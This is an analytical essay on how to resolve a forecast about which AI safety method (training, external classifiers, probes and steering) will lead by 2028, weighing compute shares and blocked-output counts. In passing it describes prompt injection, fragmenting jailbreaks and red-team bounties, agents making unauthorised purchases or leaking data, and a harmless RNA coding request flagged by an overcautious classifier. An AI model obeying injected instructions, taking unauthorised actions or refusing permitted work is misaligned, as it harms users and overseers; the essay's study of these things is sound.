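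The strongest evidence against the old term is Google DeepMind's 2026 research update, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. The researchers took Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash after pre-training, applied only supervised fine-tuning, and compared the resulting models with the production versions. The two sets performed very similarly on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals, alignment dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks. Reinforcement learning, the stage where RLHF takes place, therefore seems to add little to Gemini's safety on these measures. Google DeepMind doesn't extend the claim to other developers and says it may not hold for future Gemini models. Preferences could also have influenced training before reinforcement learning, if Google used them to choose the example answers.

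A question that uses "preference training" in the narrow sense could therefore resolve against it in 2028 because developers had replaced comparisons with documents and examples, which would not be evidence about internals. A better question would compare internals with safety training as a whole, meaning any training that changes a model's weights to make its behaviour safer. This broader category is harder for internals to beat, and anyone who expects RLHF in particular to decline would need a separate question about whether preferences are still the main part of safety training.

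### How large a lead has to be

Suppose that in 2028 safety training accounts for 40% of the chosen metric, external classifiers for 35% and internals for 25%. Training leads if the rule requires only the largest share. No method leads if the rule requires more than half, or a margin of ten percentage points over the next method. If the resolver had instead grouped methods by when they run, classifiers and internals would together have 60% and lead under all three rules.

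The largest share is the easiest threshold to meet, but the result is also the easiest to overturn, because it can depend on whether a resolver counts probes and steering as one method or two. How the other methods are grouped does not affect whether safety training has more than half.

A margin protects against measurement error. If the shares come from a random sample of $n$ cases, each credited to one method, the standard error of the gap between two shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

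$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1+p_2-(p_1-p_2)^2}{n}}$$

For shares of 40% and 35% in a sample of 1,000, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, so the 95% margin of error is roughly 5.4 points and the five-point lead could be due to chance. With 10,000 cases the margin of error would shrink to 1.7 points, but a larger sample would not remove errors from borderline classifications. Requiring a ten-point lead leaves some room for both sampling error and classification error.

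Existing definitions vary widely in how much they require. Manifold's question on relaxed adversarial training requires only that one large lab use the technique, even if the technique isn't the best of its kind. At the other extreme, the management scholar William Abernathy wrote in 1978 that a dominant product design spreads almost completely through its industry.

### The dominant-design precedent

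Abernathy helped found the field that studies how industries settle on a standard design, and researchers in that field have had to decide when one design has won. Anderson and Tushman (1990) studied cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982, and found that a single standard generally followed a technological breakthrough when patents were not a significant factor. *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (Murmann and Frenken, 2006) quotes Anderson and Tushman's definition of a dominant design as "a single configuration or a narrow range of configurations" that accounts for over 50% of new product sales or new process installations and keeps a 50% market share for at least four years.

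Much of this definition suits the 2028 forecast. It requires a majority for a minimum duration, so a brief spike doesn't count. It also applies first to new installations, which for AI would mean newly released models. Including old models still in use would make any change look slower than it is.

Four years is too long, however. Anthropic's shadow deployment of its probe cascade began in December 2025. Even if probes had taken a majority across the industry that month, the four years would not end until December 2029, so a question about 2028 could not resolve in favor of internals. AI developers also replace their models much faster than cement makers replace kilns. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had a system card out for Fable 5.1 in September. Four consecutive quarters would probably cover several releases from each large developer, which is long enough to keep one unusual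 model from deciding the result. A single day is too short to rely on, because GPT-6.2 Astra's own refusals changed sharply within weeks in SecureBio's tests.

A minimum duration also delays the answer, so a question about the four quarters of 2028 could not resolve before 2029. Anderson and Tushman held that a dominant design can be known only in retrospect, though other scholars disagree.

Murmann and Frenken reviewed the empirical studies of dominant designs and found that which design counts as dominant often depends on the level of detail the researcher chooses. Abernathy dated the internal combustion engine's victory over steam and electric engines to 1902, but also identified the V-8, one kind of combustion engine, as the dominant design of the 1930s. Likewise, safety training could stay dominant while another form of it replaces RLHF. Dominance can also be temporary. One study in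 the review found a dominant design in aircraft only from 1933 to 1942, and in motorcycles only from 1937 to 1949. After that, designs became more varied as both products came to serve a wider range of uses.

More basically, the analogy fails because safety methods are largely complements. Probes could spread to every model without displacing any training, whereas someone who buys a cement kiln chooses one design over another, so the designs' shares add up to 100% and one can grow only at another's expense. If every new model in 2028 has safety training, 90% have external classifiers and 60% have probes, all three methods pass the 50% test, and they could all keep passing it for years.

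The precedent works better for a single position in the stack. Murmann and Frenken treat a product as a system of subsystems, each of which can have its own competing designs. The first screen in a cascade is one such subsystem, and at Anthropic a probe has already replaced a small external classifier there. A forecasting question could be whether more than half of new frontier models use a probe as their first screen for four quarters in a row. This would be a good measure of probe adoption, but it would provide little evidence about whether safety still depends mainly on training.

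Murmann and Frenken also propose defining a dominant design by its core components, the ones that affect many of a product's functions and are therefore hard to change. Safety training is a strong candidate for the core of a stack. It shapes the model's answers on every subject, while a probe for weapons questions matters only for a small part of traffic. A developer that retrains a model may also have to retrain its probes, because they read that model's activations, but it can replace a probe without changing the model. This may be close to what people mean when they say that training is still the foundation of AI safety. Training could be the core even if probes stop most attacks, so question writers have to specify whether "leads" means being the core component or stopping most attacks.

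### Which harms to count

Safety layers are meant to guard against misaligned behaviour and prompt injection as well as misuse. In misaligned behaviour, the model itself does something its users and developer don't want. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that an AI agent will read and obey them. The leading method could well differ among the three problems.

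Separate classifiers are most prominent in misuse, as the contrast between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows, but forecasters still need to define which blocked requests count. Anthropic's system card for the two models describes a further classifier for requests that could speed up the development of frontier AI, such as help with building pre-training systems. Anthropic worries that answering these requests could help other developers build dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. A forecaster interested in weapons or cyberattacks might not want blocked questions about chip design, or blocked attempts to copy Claude, to count towards the lead.

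For misaligned behaviour, OpenAI puts training first. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls the model's alignment "the primary lever" and describes monitoring as an additional layer. OpenAI's test results support that ranking, but they also show the effect of written instructions, a method outside all the usual categories. In simulated workplace tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol caused outcomes such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks 18.8% of the time, against 3.4% for Astra. When OpenAI gave both models a written policy on when to ask the user for approval, Sol's rate fell to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%. The policy cut Sol's rate by more than half without changing the weights or blocking anything. OpenAI also trains Astra to follow such a policy, so the instructions and the training work together.

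Training has produced large gains against prompt injection too. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In OpenAI's own tests of attacks hidden in outside content, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so failures fell by a factor of about 18. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, found a smaller improvement when attackers had 15 attempts per scenario. The attackers' estimated success rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so training may not explain all of that improvement.

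Combining the three kinds of harm in one figure would let the most common one determine the result. A developer's agents might encounter thousands of clumsy prompt injections for every serious request about weapons, and a method that stopped only the injections would appear to lead. Using a separate forecasting question for each kind of harm avoids this. The main question should cover misuse, because developers already run all three kinds of layer against it and the outcome is uncertain. On current evidence, training would start well ahead in a question about misaligned behaviour.

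### Which developers to count

How a resolver combines developers can also reverse the answer. Suppose safety training has a 55% share at each of two developers and 10% at a third, with internals making up the rest. Training leads at two of the three developers, but internals lead the unweighted average, 60% to 40%. If the third developer had very few users, weighting by users would put training ahead again.

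Weighting by use best matches what the forecast is about, because it reflects how many people depend on each stack. But companies count users differently, and an app's user count doesn't measure traffic from businesses that build on its model. Giving equal weight to each developer on a fixed list is cruder but much easier to apply. The question should name the developers in advance and specify what happens if one closes or merges with another. Otherwise the list may shrink to the developers that publish the most about their safeguards, which may not be typical.

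Whether to include open-weight developers should be a separate decision. A company that publishes a model's weights can't make other people run its classifiers or probes, so the model's safety will usually depend much more on training. Including several such companies would favour training even if every large commercial service had moved to internals. For commercial developers, the natural unit is the public version of their most capable model, such as Fable 5.1 rather than Mythos 5.1, for which Anthropic relaxes some safeguards for vetted users.

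### When no method leads

Even with these choices, the correct answer may be that no method leads, because the shares are too close or every method falls short of half. A large part of the protection may also come from measures outside the three groups. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, for instance, has headings for account enforcement and trusted access, which gives selected users different permissions.

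A yes-or-no question about whether safety training will still lead hides the chance that no method will. Suppose a forecaster gives safety training a 50% chance of leading, external classifiers 15%, internals 10% and no method 25%. The forecaster would answer 50%, and a reader might take the other 50% as the chance that internals will lead, which is five times too high. A question with all four outcomes as answers would show each probability separately.

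Resolving a question as "no method leads" also has to be separate from annulling it. If the rule requires a majority and the resolver can establish that the shares are 40%, 35% and 25%, the answer is "no method leads" and the platform should score the forecasts. Annulment is for cases where developers haven't published enough for anyone to work out the shares. If a resolver annulled the question whenever the result was close, forecasters who had correctly predicted a close result would get no credit.

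## Share of compute

The first candidate metric is the share of computing power, or compute, that each method takes. To calculate it, a resolver decides whether to count the compute that goes into training, the compute that goes into running the product, or both. The resolver then picks a denominator, assigns every computing job to one method using the rule based on what the method changes or reads, and adds up the jobs:

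$$s_m = \frac{\sum_{j \in J_m} C_j}{C_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $s_m$ is the share of method $m$, $J_m$ is the set of jobs assigned to it, $C_j$ is the compute that job $j$ used, and $C_{\text{total}}$ is the denominator. Researchers usually measure compute in FLOPs, the arithmetic operations that chips perform, or in GPU-hours, the time a job occupies the chips.

### Training costs, running costs and the denominator

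Whether the metric covers training compute or inference compute can decide which method leads. Safety training uses almost all of its compute before release. Once the model is in use, its refusals take no extra compute, and a two-line refusal takes less than the answer it replaces. (A model that reasons over a written safety policy is an exception, because it spends tokens on the policy.) An external classifier takes fairly little compute to train but reads traffic for as long as the product runs. Safety training will therefore tend to lead on training compute alone, and external classifiers on inference compute alone. Methods that use model internals lead on neither, because probes take little compute to train or run.

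If the resolver counts both training and inference compute, which method leads can depend on the date. Suppose a model's safety training took $10^{23}$ FLOPs, and its external classifier uses an average of 440 million FLOPs per token of traffic. At a trillion tokens a day, the classifier's total compute would overtake that of the training after about 227 days, even if nobody changed the safeguards.

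The choice of denominator matters only if the leading method must have more than half of the compute, because the method with the largest share is the same under any common total. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final training runs of released models used 9.6% of research and development compute at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to other work, such as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. With all R&D compute as the denominator, safety training would be far below half even if every final run counted as safety training. A majority rule therefore needs a narrower total, such as all compute spent on safety, but developers don't publish that figure.

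OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. This seems to refer to Safety Reasoner, a model OpenAI uses internally to judge content against a written policy, which makes it an external classifier. OpenAI doesn't say whether "total compute" covers one product's traffic, everything it ran at the time, or something else. It does say that it often starts a new model with stricter policies and relatively large amounts of compute for Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. The share could therefore be much higher in launch week than six months later.

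Pledges of compute have similar problems. In 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to superalignment over four years. That amount was fixed, so once the company's total compute had tripled, it would be less than 7% of the total. The pledge also didn't divide the compute between methods, so even if OpenAI had kept it in full, Ruth and Tom could not have used it to decide which method led.

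### What a cascade does to the shares

The costs of Anthropic's cascade show how badly the metric handles a stack. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the cost of a probe with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, using figures of 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A linear probe that reads every layer needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, so for each token it needs about

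$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000 \text{ FLOPs}$$

Gemma 3 4B, a small external model, needs about 8 billion FLOPs per token (two for each of its 4 billion parameters), roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe.

In the shadow deployment, the probe screened all traffic and passed about 5.5% of it to the external classifier. Combining this rate with the Gemma illustration gives a rough split of the monitoring compute. (The real system uses Claude models, so its exact split will differ.) The external model uses 0.055 × 8 billion = 440 million FLOPs for an average token of traffic, and the probe uses 377,000. The probe's share is

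$$\frac{377{,}000}{440{,}000{,}000 + 377{,}000} \approx 0.09\%$$

The probe processes all traffic and clears about 94.5% of it on its own, yet accounts for less than 0.1% of the monitoring compute. For its share to reach half, the system would have to send fewer than one token in 21,000 to the external model. Steering would account for an even smaller share, because adding a ready-made vector to one layer of this size takes 4,096 additions per token, about 1% of the compute the probe uses.

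Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* similarly reports that its probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as language-model monitors. The cascade that pairs a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash costs roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash alone. A method that uses so little compute can't lead by share of compute, however much it contributes to safety.

Efficiency gains also make a method appear to be in decline. Cunningham and colleagues measured compute overhead relative to that of their separate input and output classifiers, which they set at 100%. The single classifier that reads the whole exchange had an overhead of 150%, the cascade of two external classifiers 27.8%, and the probe cascade 3.5%. In absolute terms, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the original system raised compute costs by 23.7%, while the new one would add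 roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic. A resolver who tracked this overhead would conclude that Anthropic had almost stopped monitoring, although red-teamers found fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt in the probe cascade than in the other three systems.

The metric also barely registers a probe taking over an external classifier's job. In the cascade of two external classifiers, the first cost about a third as much as the second to run and read everything, while the second read about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier's cost for reading all traffic is 1, the first stage's share was

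$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 0.1} \approx 77\%$$

which matches the figure that Cunningham and colleagues report. When a probe took over the screening, that 77% fell to almost nothing. The remaining cost was the second classifier's, now for 5.5% of traffic, which explains why the new system was about eight times cheaper (0.433 ÷ 0.055 = 7.9). External classifiers had 100% of the monitoring compute before the change and more than 99.9% after it. Tom's favoured method had taken over the first screen, and its share had risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

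### Joint costs

Safety training's share is also difficult to measure because the same compute often makes a model both safer and more capable. Accountants call this a joint cost. For example, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model whose Chinese developer, DeepSeek, merged training in reasoning, work as an agent and alignment with human preferences into a single stage of reinforcement learning. Fixed rules determine the reward for reasoning and agent tasks, while a reward model scores general tasks against a rubric written for each prompt. DeepSeek mixed the tasks partly to keep the model from forgetting one skill while it learned another, so the general tasks may help preserve reasoning and vice versa.

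Dividing such a stage's compute between capabilities and safety requires a convention. Suppose the stage used 100 units of compute, when a stage for capabilities alone would have used 90 and a stage for safety alone would have used 30. Safety training gets 10 units if Ruth counts only what it added to the total, 30 if she counts what it would have needed by itself, and 25 if she divides the 100 units in proportion to the two separate amounts. All three conventions are reasonable, but if external classifiers used 20 units, they would lead under the first and trail under the other two. An outsider has no way to learn the 90 and the 30, and the developer may not know them either, since it would have to run the separate stages to measure them.

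Estimating safety's share of compute from its share of prompts is easier but can be very misleading. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the energy used by Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. During reinforcement learning, the reasoning models generated answers that averaged more than 10,000 tokens. For the larger model, generating these answers used 87% of the energy of its separate post-training. If a fifth of prompts concerned safety and drew answers of 500 tokens, while the rest drew 10,000, safety would have 20% of the prompts but only 1.2% of the generated tokens. Tokens are the better measure because they track compute more closely.

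Synthetic data are another source of shared compute. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI asks whether a smaller model's total should include the compute that trained a larger model, if the larger one wrote training data for it. The same question applies to safety examples that one model writes for another. Morrison and colleagues reported data generation separately, at about 4.9 million GPU-hours, because it ran on a different type of chip and the hours were not comparable.

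### Post-training as a stand-in

A resolver who can't isolate safety training might use all of post-training instead, since more figures are available. Post-training was once a tiny part of the total. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives it 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU-hours. Epoch AI estimates that most language models had about 100 times more pre-training than post-training until new techniques for reasoning models arrived around September 2024. Some developers now report much higher shares:

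| Model | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Post-training, in GPU-hours | 0.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | Post-training specific to this version, in GPU-hours of final runs | 0.6% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | Post-training specific to this version, in GPU-hours of final runs | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Post-training budget, relative to pre-training and post-training together | Over 9% |
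| Olmo 3, all versions | Reinforcement learning only, in GPU-hours including experiments | 17% |
| Composer 1.5 | Post-training compute, relative to pre-training and post-training together | Over 50% |
| Composer 2.5 | Additional training and reinforcement learning on a base model | 85% |

The two 32B versions of Olmo 3 have the same base model, but the share is about 12 times higher for the one trained to reason at length. Both figures are slightly low because the base already includes some fine-tuning. The last two rows come from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, the company scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further on the same base model as Composer 1. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, so Moonshot did most of the pre-training.

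Reinforcement learning's share of compute may keep growing. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that, for a fixed amount of compute, the share that gives the best performance rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Frontier models are much larger, so this trend is at most weak evidence about them.

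This growth doesn't show that developers use more compute for safety training. Cursor used the extra compute to improve its models' coding. Much of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is right, as in mathematics. The Olmo stage closest to preference training in the narrow sense is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Morrison and colleagues describe its final runs as small. Post-training's share of compute could therefore rise for years while preference training's share fell.

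Counting experiments changes the proportions again. For Olmo 3, development work such as failed runs and tests of different settings took 82.2% of all GPU-hours. It took 68.5% of the compute for pre-training but 97.1% for DPO, because the team tried many candidates before a short final run. Including development therefore multiplies pre-training compute by about 3 and DPO compute by about 34, which makes DPO roughly 11 times larger relative to pre-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the models' technical report, reports elapsed time instead. The roughly nine days it gives for post-training include repeated runs of each stage to find good settings, so a count of days can also mix final runs with experiments.

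### The Manifold question on fine-tuning

Manifold's question on whether fine-tuning would overtake pre-training before 2026 did not require isolating safety, and its rules cover many hard cases, but it still stalled. The model must date from after 2022 and perform at the frontier. Training on synthetic data counts as fine-tuning, and training on text and images together counts as pre-training by default. If all the best models start mixing reinforcement learning or instruction training into the initial phase, the creator will probably resolve the question as ambiguous.

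One rule defines frontier performance by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and mistakenly requires a score "above" the best from a year earlier. Lower perplexity is better, so a resolver has to read "above" as "better than".

In December 2025, with the market due to close on January 2, Manifold showed a 42% chance of YES. The creator then used a rule allowing an extra year when the outcome is unclear, and the chance was 37% after the market reopened. The question will resolve N/A unless someone produces the FLOP numbers for a 2025 run by December 31, 2026.

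The figures xAI has published for Grok 4, the leading candidate, don't show what share of its training compute went to reinforcement learning. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used 10 times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, but that ratio doesn't help without the figure for Grok 3. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, but this total covers all of the model's training and is based largely on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls "often vague".

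A split in GPU-hours might not be enough either, because the question is about FLOPs. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, since much of the work is generating answers. Denain and Wu's main assumption is that chips run at 15–35% of their peak speed in pre-training and at 5–20% in reinforcement learning. If a developer spent 60% of its GPU-hours on reinforcement learning at 10% of peak speed, and 40% on pre-training at 30%, reinforcement learning would account for only a third of the FLOPs. The question would then resolve NO, even though most of the chip time went to fine-tuning.

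Cursor's statement that Composer 1.5 used more compute in post-training than in pre-training is the kind of evidence the creator needed. But Composer 1 dates from October 2025 and Composer 1.5 came out a few months later, so it was probably too late. It is also a coding model, so it might not have qualified as a frontier model.

A question on safety training's share of compute would be harder to resolve than the Manifold question. The creator of the Manifold question needs two numbers that the model's developer presumably has. A resolver of the 2028 forecast would also need to know how compute in the mixed stages was split between safety training and other training, which the developer may never have worked out.

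### The case for compute and the figures it needs

One advantage of compute as a metric is that it is expensive and scarce, so a developer that spends it on safety has less for making its models more capable. A developer can write three extra pages about interpretability in a few days, but spending 16% of a large product's compute on safety reasoning costs a great deal of money. Unlike test results, compute spending can also show commitment to a method before anyone knows whether it works.

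But only actual spending is expensive to fake, and a developer can change the shares without changing its spending. To help safety training lead, it could relabel more of a mixed reinforcement learning stage as safety work without running any extra jobs. To help external classifiers lead, it could have them read all traffic instead of 5.5%. This would cost 18 times as much and raise their share even if they stopped no more attacks, so the metric would reward waste.

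Better disclosure would solve the accounting problems. Morrison and colleagues recommend that developers report the cost of each stage of post-training and, at a minimum, a multiplier for the experiments behind the final runs. Their own accounts for Olmo 3 show that this is feasible even for a complex series of stages. To make compute usable for the 2028 forecast, developers would also have to publish:

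- the tokens generated in reinforcement learning for prompts whose rewards judge safety
- the compute that each classifier and probe uses, as a percentage of the compute for the traffic it guards
- the convention for dividing mixed stages, with earlier years recalculated whenever it changes

Developers would need to give these figures in FLOPs as well as GPU-hours. Even then, the probe in Anthropic's cascade would account for less than 0.1% of the monitoring compute. Full disclosure would make the metric a good measure of how much compute developers use for safety, but it would still be a poor guide to which method safety depends on.

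Some of the figures may come from financial filings. Denain and Wu's best source so far is the documents that MiniMax and Z.ai published before they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Those documents gave total spending on R&D compute, and Denain and Wu expect more opportunities when OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic go public. However, investors have little reason to demand a much finer breakdown by safety method.

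## Share of blocked harmful outputs: what can be counted

Compute measures what a developer spends on a method. The second candidate metric, the share of harmful outputs that each method blocks, measures what the developer gets for it, so it should be more valid. If $B_m$ is the number of harmful outputs that method $m$ blocked during the year, its share is

$$s_m = \frac{B_m}{\sum_k B_k}$$

To find $B_m$, a resolver needs a definition of a block, a way to judge which blocked outputs would have been harmful, and a population of requests to count, all of which are hard to establish for live traffic. The resolver also needs a rule for dividing credit when several layers would have stopped the same request, but that is a separate problem.

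### What counts as a block

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that after a classifier detects misuse, the company can stop Claude from responding, add instructions that steer its answer, warn the user, or close the account. Fable 5 can also fall back to another model.

Suppose a user plans to ask for malware 20 times. If a classifier stops every answer, the log shows 20 blocks. If Anthropic closes the account after the first request, the log shows one block and one ban, although the ban prevented the other 19 requests. If added instructions lead Claude to write harmless code instead, one person might count 20 blocks, while another might count none because the user got 20 answers.

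A count of blocked outputs would miss the effect of a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model), because the prompt is always present and isn't triggered by particular outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that, in tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately in 58% without a system prompt and in 96% with the one used on claude.ai. The samples were small, with margins of error of 14 and 6 percentage points, but the improvement is large.

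Blocks can also be partial. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that during an early bug bounty, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. A log would have recorded a block even though the user received more of the answer. Refusals can be partial too. In Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, most of the answers scored as refusals weren't flat refusals, and often Fable 5 had partly complied, for example with a brief outline and counterarguments instead of a one-sided essay.

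The hardest interventions to count are those that users can't see. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that weakened its answers to requests about frontier AI development without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. Gizmodo quoted the original system card as listing methods "such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", the last of which trains a small number of weights. Under the rule that classifies methods by what they change, steering is internals-based, fine-tuning is training, and prompt modification is neither. The wording doesn't show which of these Anthropic used.

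After researchers objected, Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback within days. If it had not, a major commercial model might have used activation steering in production without producing any blocks that users could report.

### What training prevents

Classifier blocks are fairly easy to log. When one of Fable 5's classifiers blocks a request in the developer interface, the response includes a structured category for the refusal, and some Claude products record an event whenever a fallback occurs. Refusals that come from training are harder to count because they are ordinary text. A developer would have to run another model over all the answers and decide how to label partial refusals. An outsider can't do this without access to the traffic.

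Training also prevents harmful outputs without any refusal. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 answered an opening question about conventional weapons with more technical background than reviewers thought wise, but still withheld operational details. Such a conversation contains no record of the instructions the model left out.

To count these omissions, a resolver would need to know what the model would have written without its safety training. A developer could estimate this by giving the same requests to a "helpful-only" version, which lacks training in harmlessness. Anthropic already uses such versions to test for dangerous capabilities. Doing this for real traffic would mean generating harmful answers to users' requests, so a developer would probably do it only for a small sample, if at all. Without such an estimate, a count based on logged events will favour classifiers and probes,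 no matter how much harmful output the training prevents.

### Which blocked requests were harmful

Even a complete log would not show how much harm the blocks prevented. If a classifier stops an answer halfway, nobody knows how useful the rest would have been. Jailbreaks also often make a model less capable, so some blocked attackers would have received a wrong or useless answer anyway. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks that split a request into several fragments and disguise the output. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other.

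Intent is often impossible to judge from the text. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system to test its defences | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
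| Benign | Debugging | Allow |

In high-risk dual-use work, whether a request is legitimate or harmful depends on who is making it and whether they have permission. A professional tester and a criminal can send the same request. Counting every blocked penetration test as harmful might therefore give classifiers a share many times larger than counting only those with evidence of a crime.

The boundary also moves over time. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. As those models improve, high-risk requests become low-risk, so a request that counts as harmful in 2026 might not in 2028, even if its wording and the model's answer are the same.

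The term "false positive" is also ambiguous, because a flag can be judged by whether the request was harmful or by whether the classifier worked as designed. Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, describes asking Fable 5 to help rewrite salmon, a program for analysing RNA data, in the programming language Rust. The system immediately flagged the request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. The request was plainly harmless, so by the first standard the flag was a mistake. But at launch Anthropic wanted most biology requests to fall back, so if the mention of RNA triggered the biology classifier, it worked as designed. A metric of blocked harm has to use the first standard, but a developer's own error rates may use the second.

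### Why most flags can be false

Even an accurate detector will mostly flag harmless requests if harmful ones are rare enough. Let $\pi$ be the fraction of requests that are harmful, $r$ the fraction of harmful requests that the detector flags, and $f$ the fraction of harmless requests that it flags by mistake. The fraction of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier flags 95% of the harmful requests and only 0.1% of the harmless ones:

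| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 950 |
| Harmless | 9,999,000 | 9,999 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 10,949 |

Fewer than 9% of the flags are correct. The total number of flags also depends more on false alarms than on harmful requests. If the number of harmful requests doubled, flags would rise by only about 9%. If the developer instead halved the false alarm rate, flags would fall by about 46%, although the classifier would still stop the same 950 harmful requests.

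A resolver with access to the flagged requests could correct for this by checking a random sample. With a sample of 1,000, the estimate of 950 harmful requests would have a margin of error of about 190. The 50 harmful requests that the classifier missed would be much harder to find because they are among almost 10 million unflagged requests. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged requests would probably include none of the 50. Trained refusals of harmful requests are also hard to count if the developer has no reliable way to pick them out.

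### The August 2026 biology update

The number of blocks can change a lot for reasons other than harm, as it did with Fable 5. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries at launch, which let it release the model for other uses while it refined the classifier.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the classifier's constitution, the rules for what it allows and blocks, to describe benign uses in detail. It used the new rules to generate training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results now get through much more often, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research.

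The classifier therefore had the same role as before but blocked far fewer requests, which could change the outcome of the forecast. For example, if it had caused 1,000 biology fallbacks a day, 20 of them for harmful requests, while training led Fable 5 to refuse another 300 biology requests, the classifier would have accounted for 77% of all blocks before the update. With 150 fallbacks after the update, its share would have been 33%. Training would then have taken the lead, even if the classifier still caught the same 20 harmful requests and safety had not changed.

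Counting only blocks of harmful outputs would avoid this false reversal. But Anthropic's announcement gives only the percentage fall in fallbacks, not the number of fallbacks before or after, or the fraction that involved harmful outputs.

We also can't calculate the new overall rate from the 85% figure without knowing what share of fallbacks concerned biology. Suppose the launch rate, reported as under 5% of sessions, had been exactly 5%, with one fallback in each of those sessions. The update would have reduced the rate to about 2.9% if half of those fallbacks concerned biology, but only to about 4.6% if a tenth did.

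Counts can rise for similar reasons. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in July, it added a cybersecurity classifier and acknowledged that it flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A resolver who compared June with July could have mistaken the extra flags for a growing contribution from classifiers.

### Two refusal rates for the same generation

Even the figures for one generation of classifiers can differ by a factor of five. Sharma and colleagues reported that the original Constitutional Classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on Claude.ai traffic. Cunningham and colleagues cite that figure but list 0.073% for that generation in their comparison of systems.

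The 0.38 figure is for classifiers that Anthropic trained to block information about chemical weapons. The 0.073% figure is for a later implementation that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic measured it in the first week after deployment. The later system had a lower rate despite its wider scope, so scope alone can't explain the gap. Differences in the classifiers, their thresholds and the traffic could all have contributed.

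The newer probe cascade's apparent progress depends heavily on the baseline. Its flag rate of 0.05% is more than 85% lower than the 0.38% baseline, but only about a third lower than the 0.073% baseline. Both comparisons use published figures, so a question asking whether false alarms had fallen by half could resolve either way.

Flag rates also depend heavily on the threshold the developer sets. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for the older pair of classifiers and the single classifier that replaced it so that each system refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In production, where the systems guarded different models, the pair refused almost twice as much traffic as the single classifier. A developer could also raise its flag count at any time by lowering the threshold, and most of the additional flags would probably be false.

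### Who sends the requests

The count also depends on how persistent attackers are. Suppose 100 people each make one harmful request, which the model refuses because of its training, and one attacker makes 400 attempts that a classifier stops. The classifier accounts for 80% of the blocks if the resolver counts requests, but about 1% if the resolver counts people. Neither unit is obviously right, since someone who tries 400 times may be much more dangerous than someone who gives up after one refusal.

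Even a controlled test needs a rule for whom to count. Cunningham and colleagues counted only attempts by red-teamers who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers, because some participants might have been using the access for purposes other than red-teaming. This rule makes sense for a bug bounty, but in live traffic it would exclude attackers whom the classifiers rarely caught.

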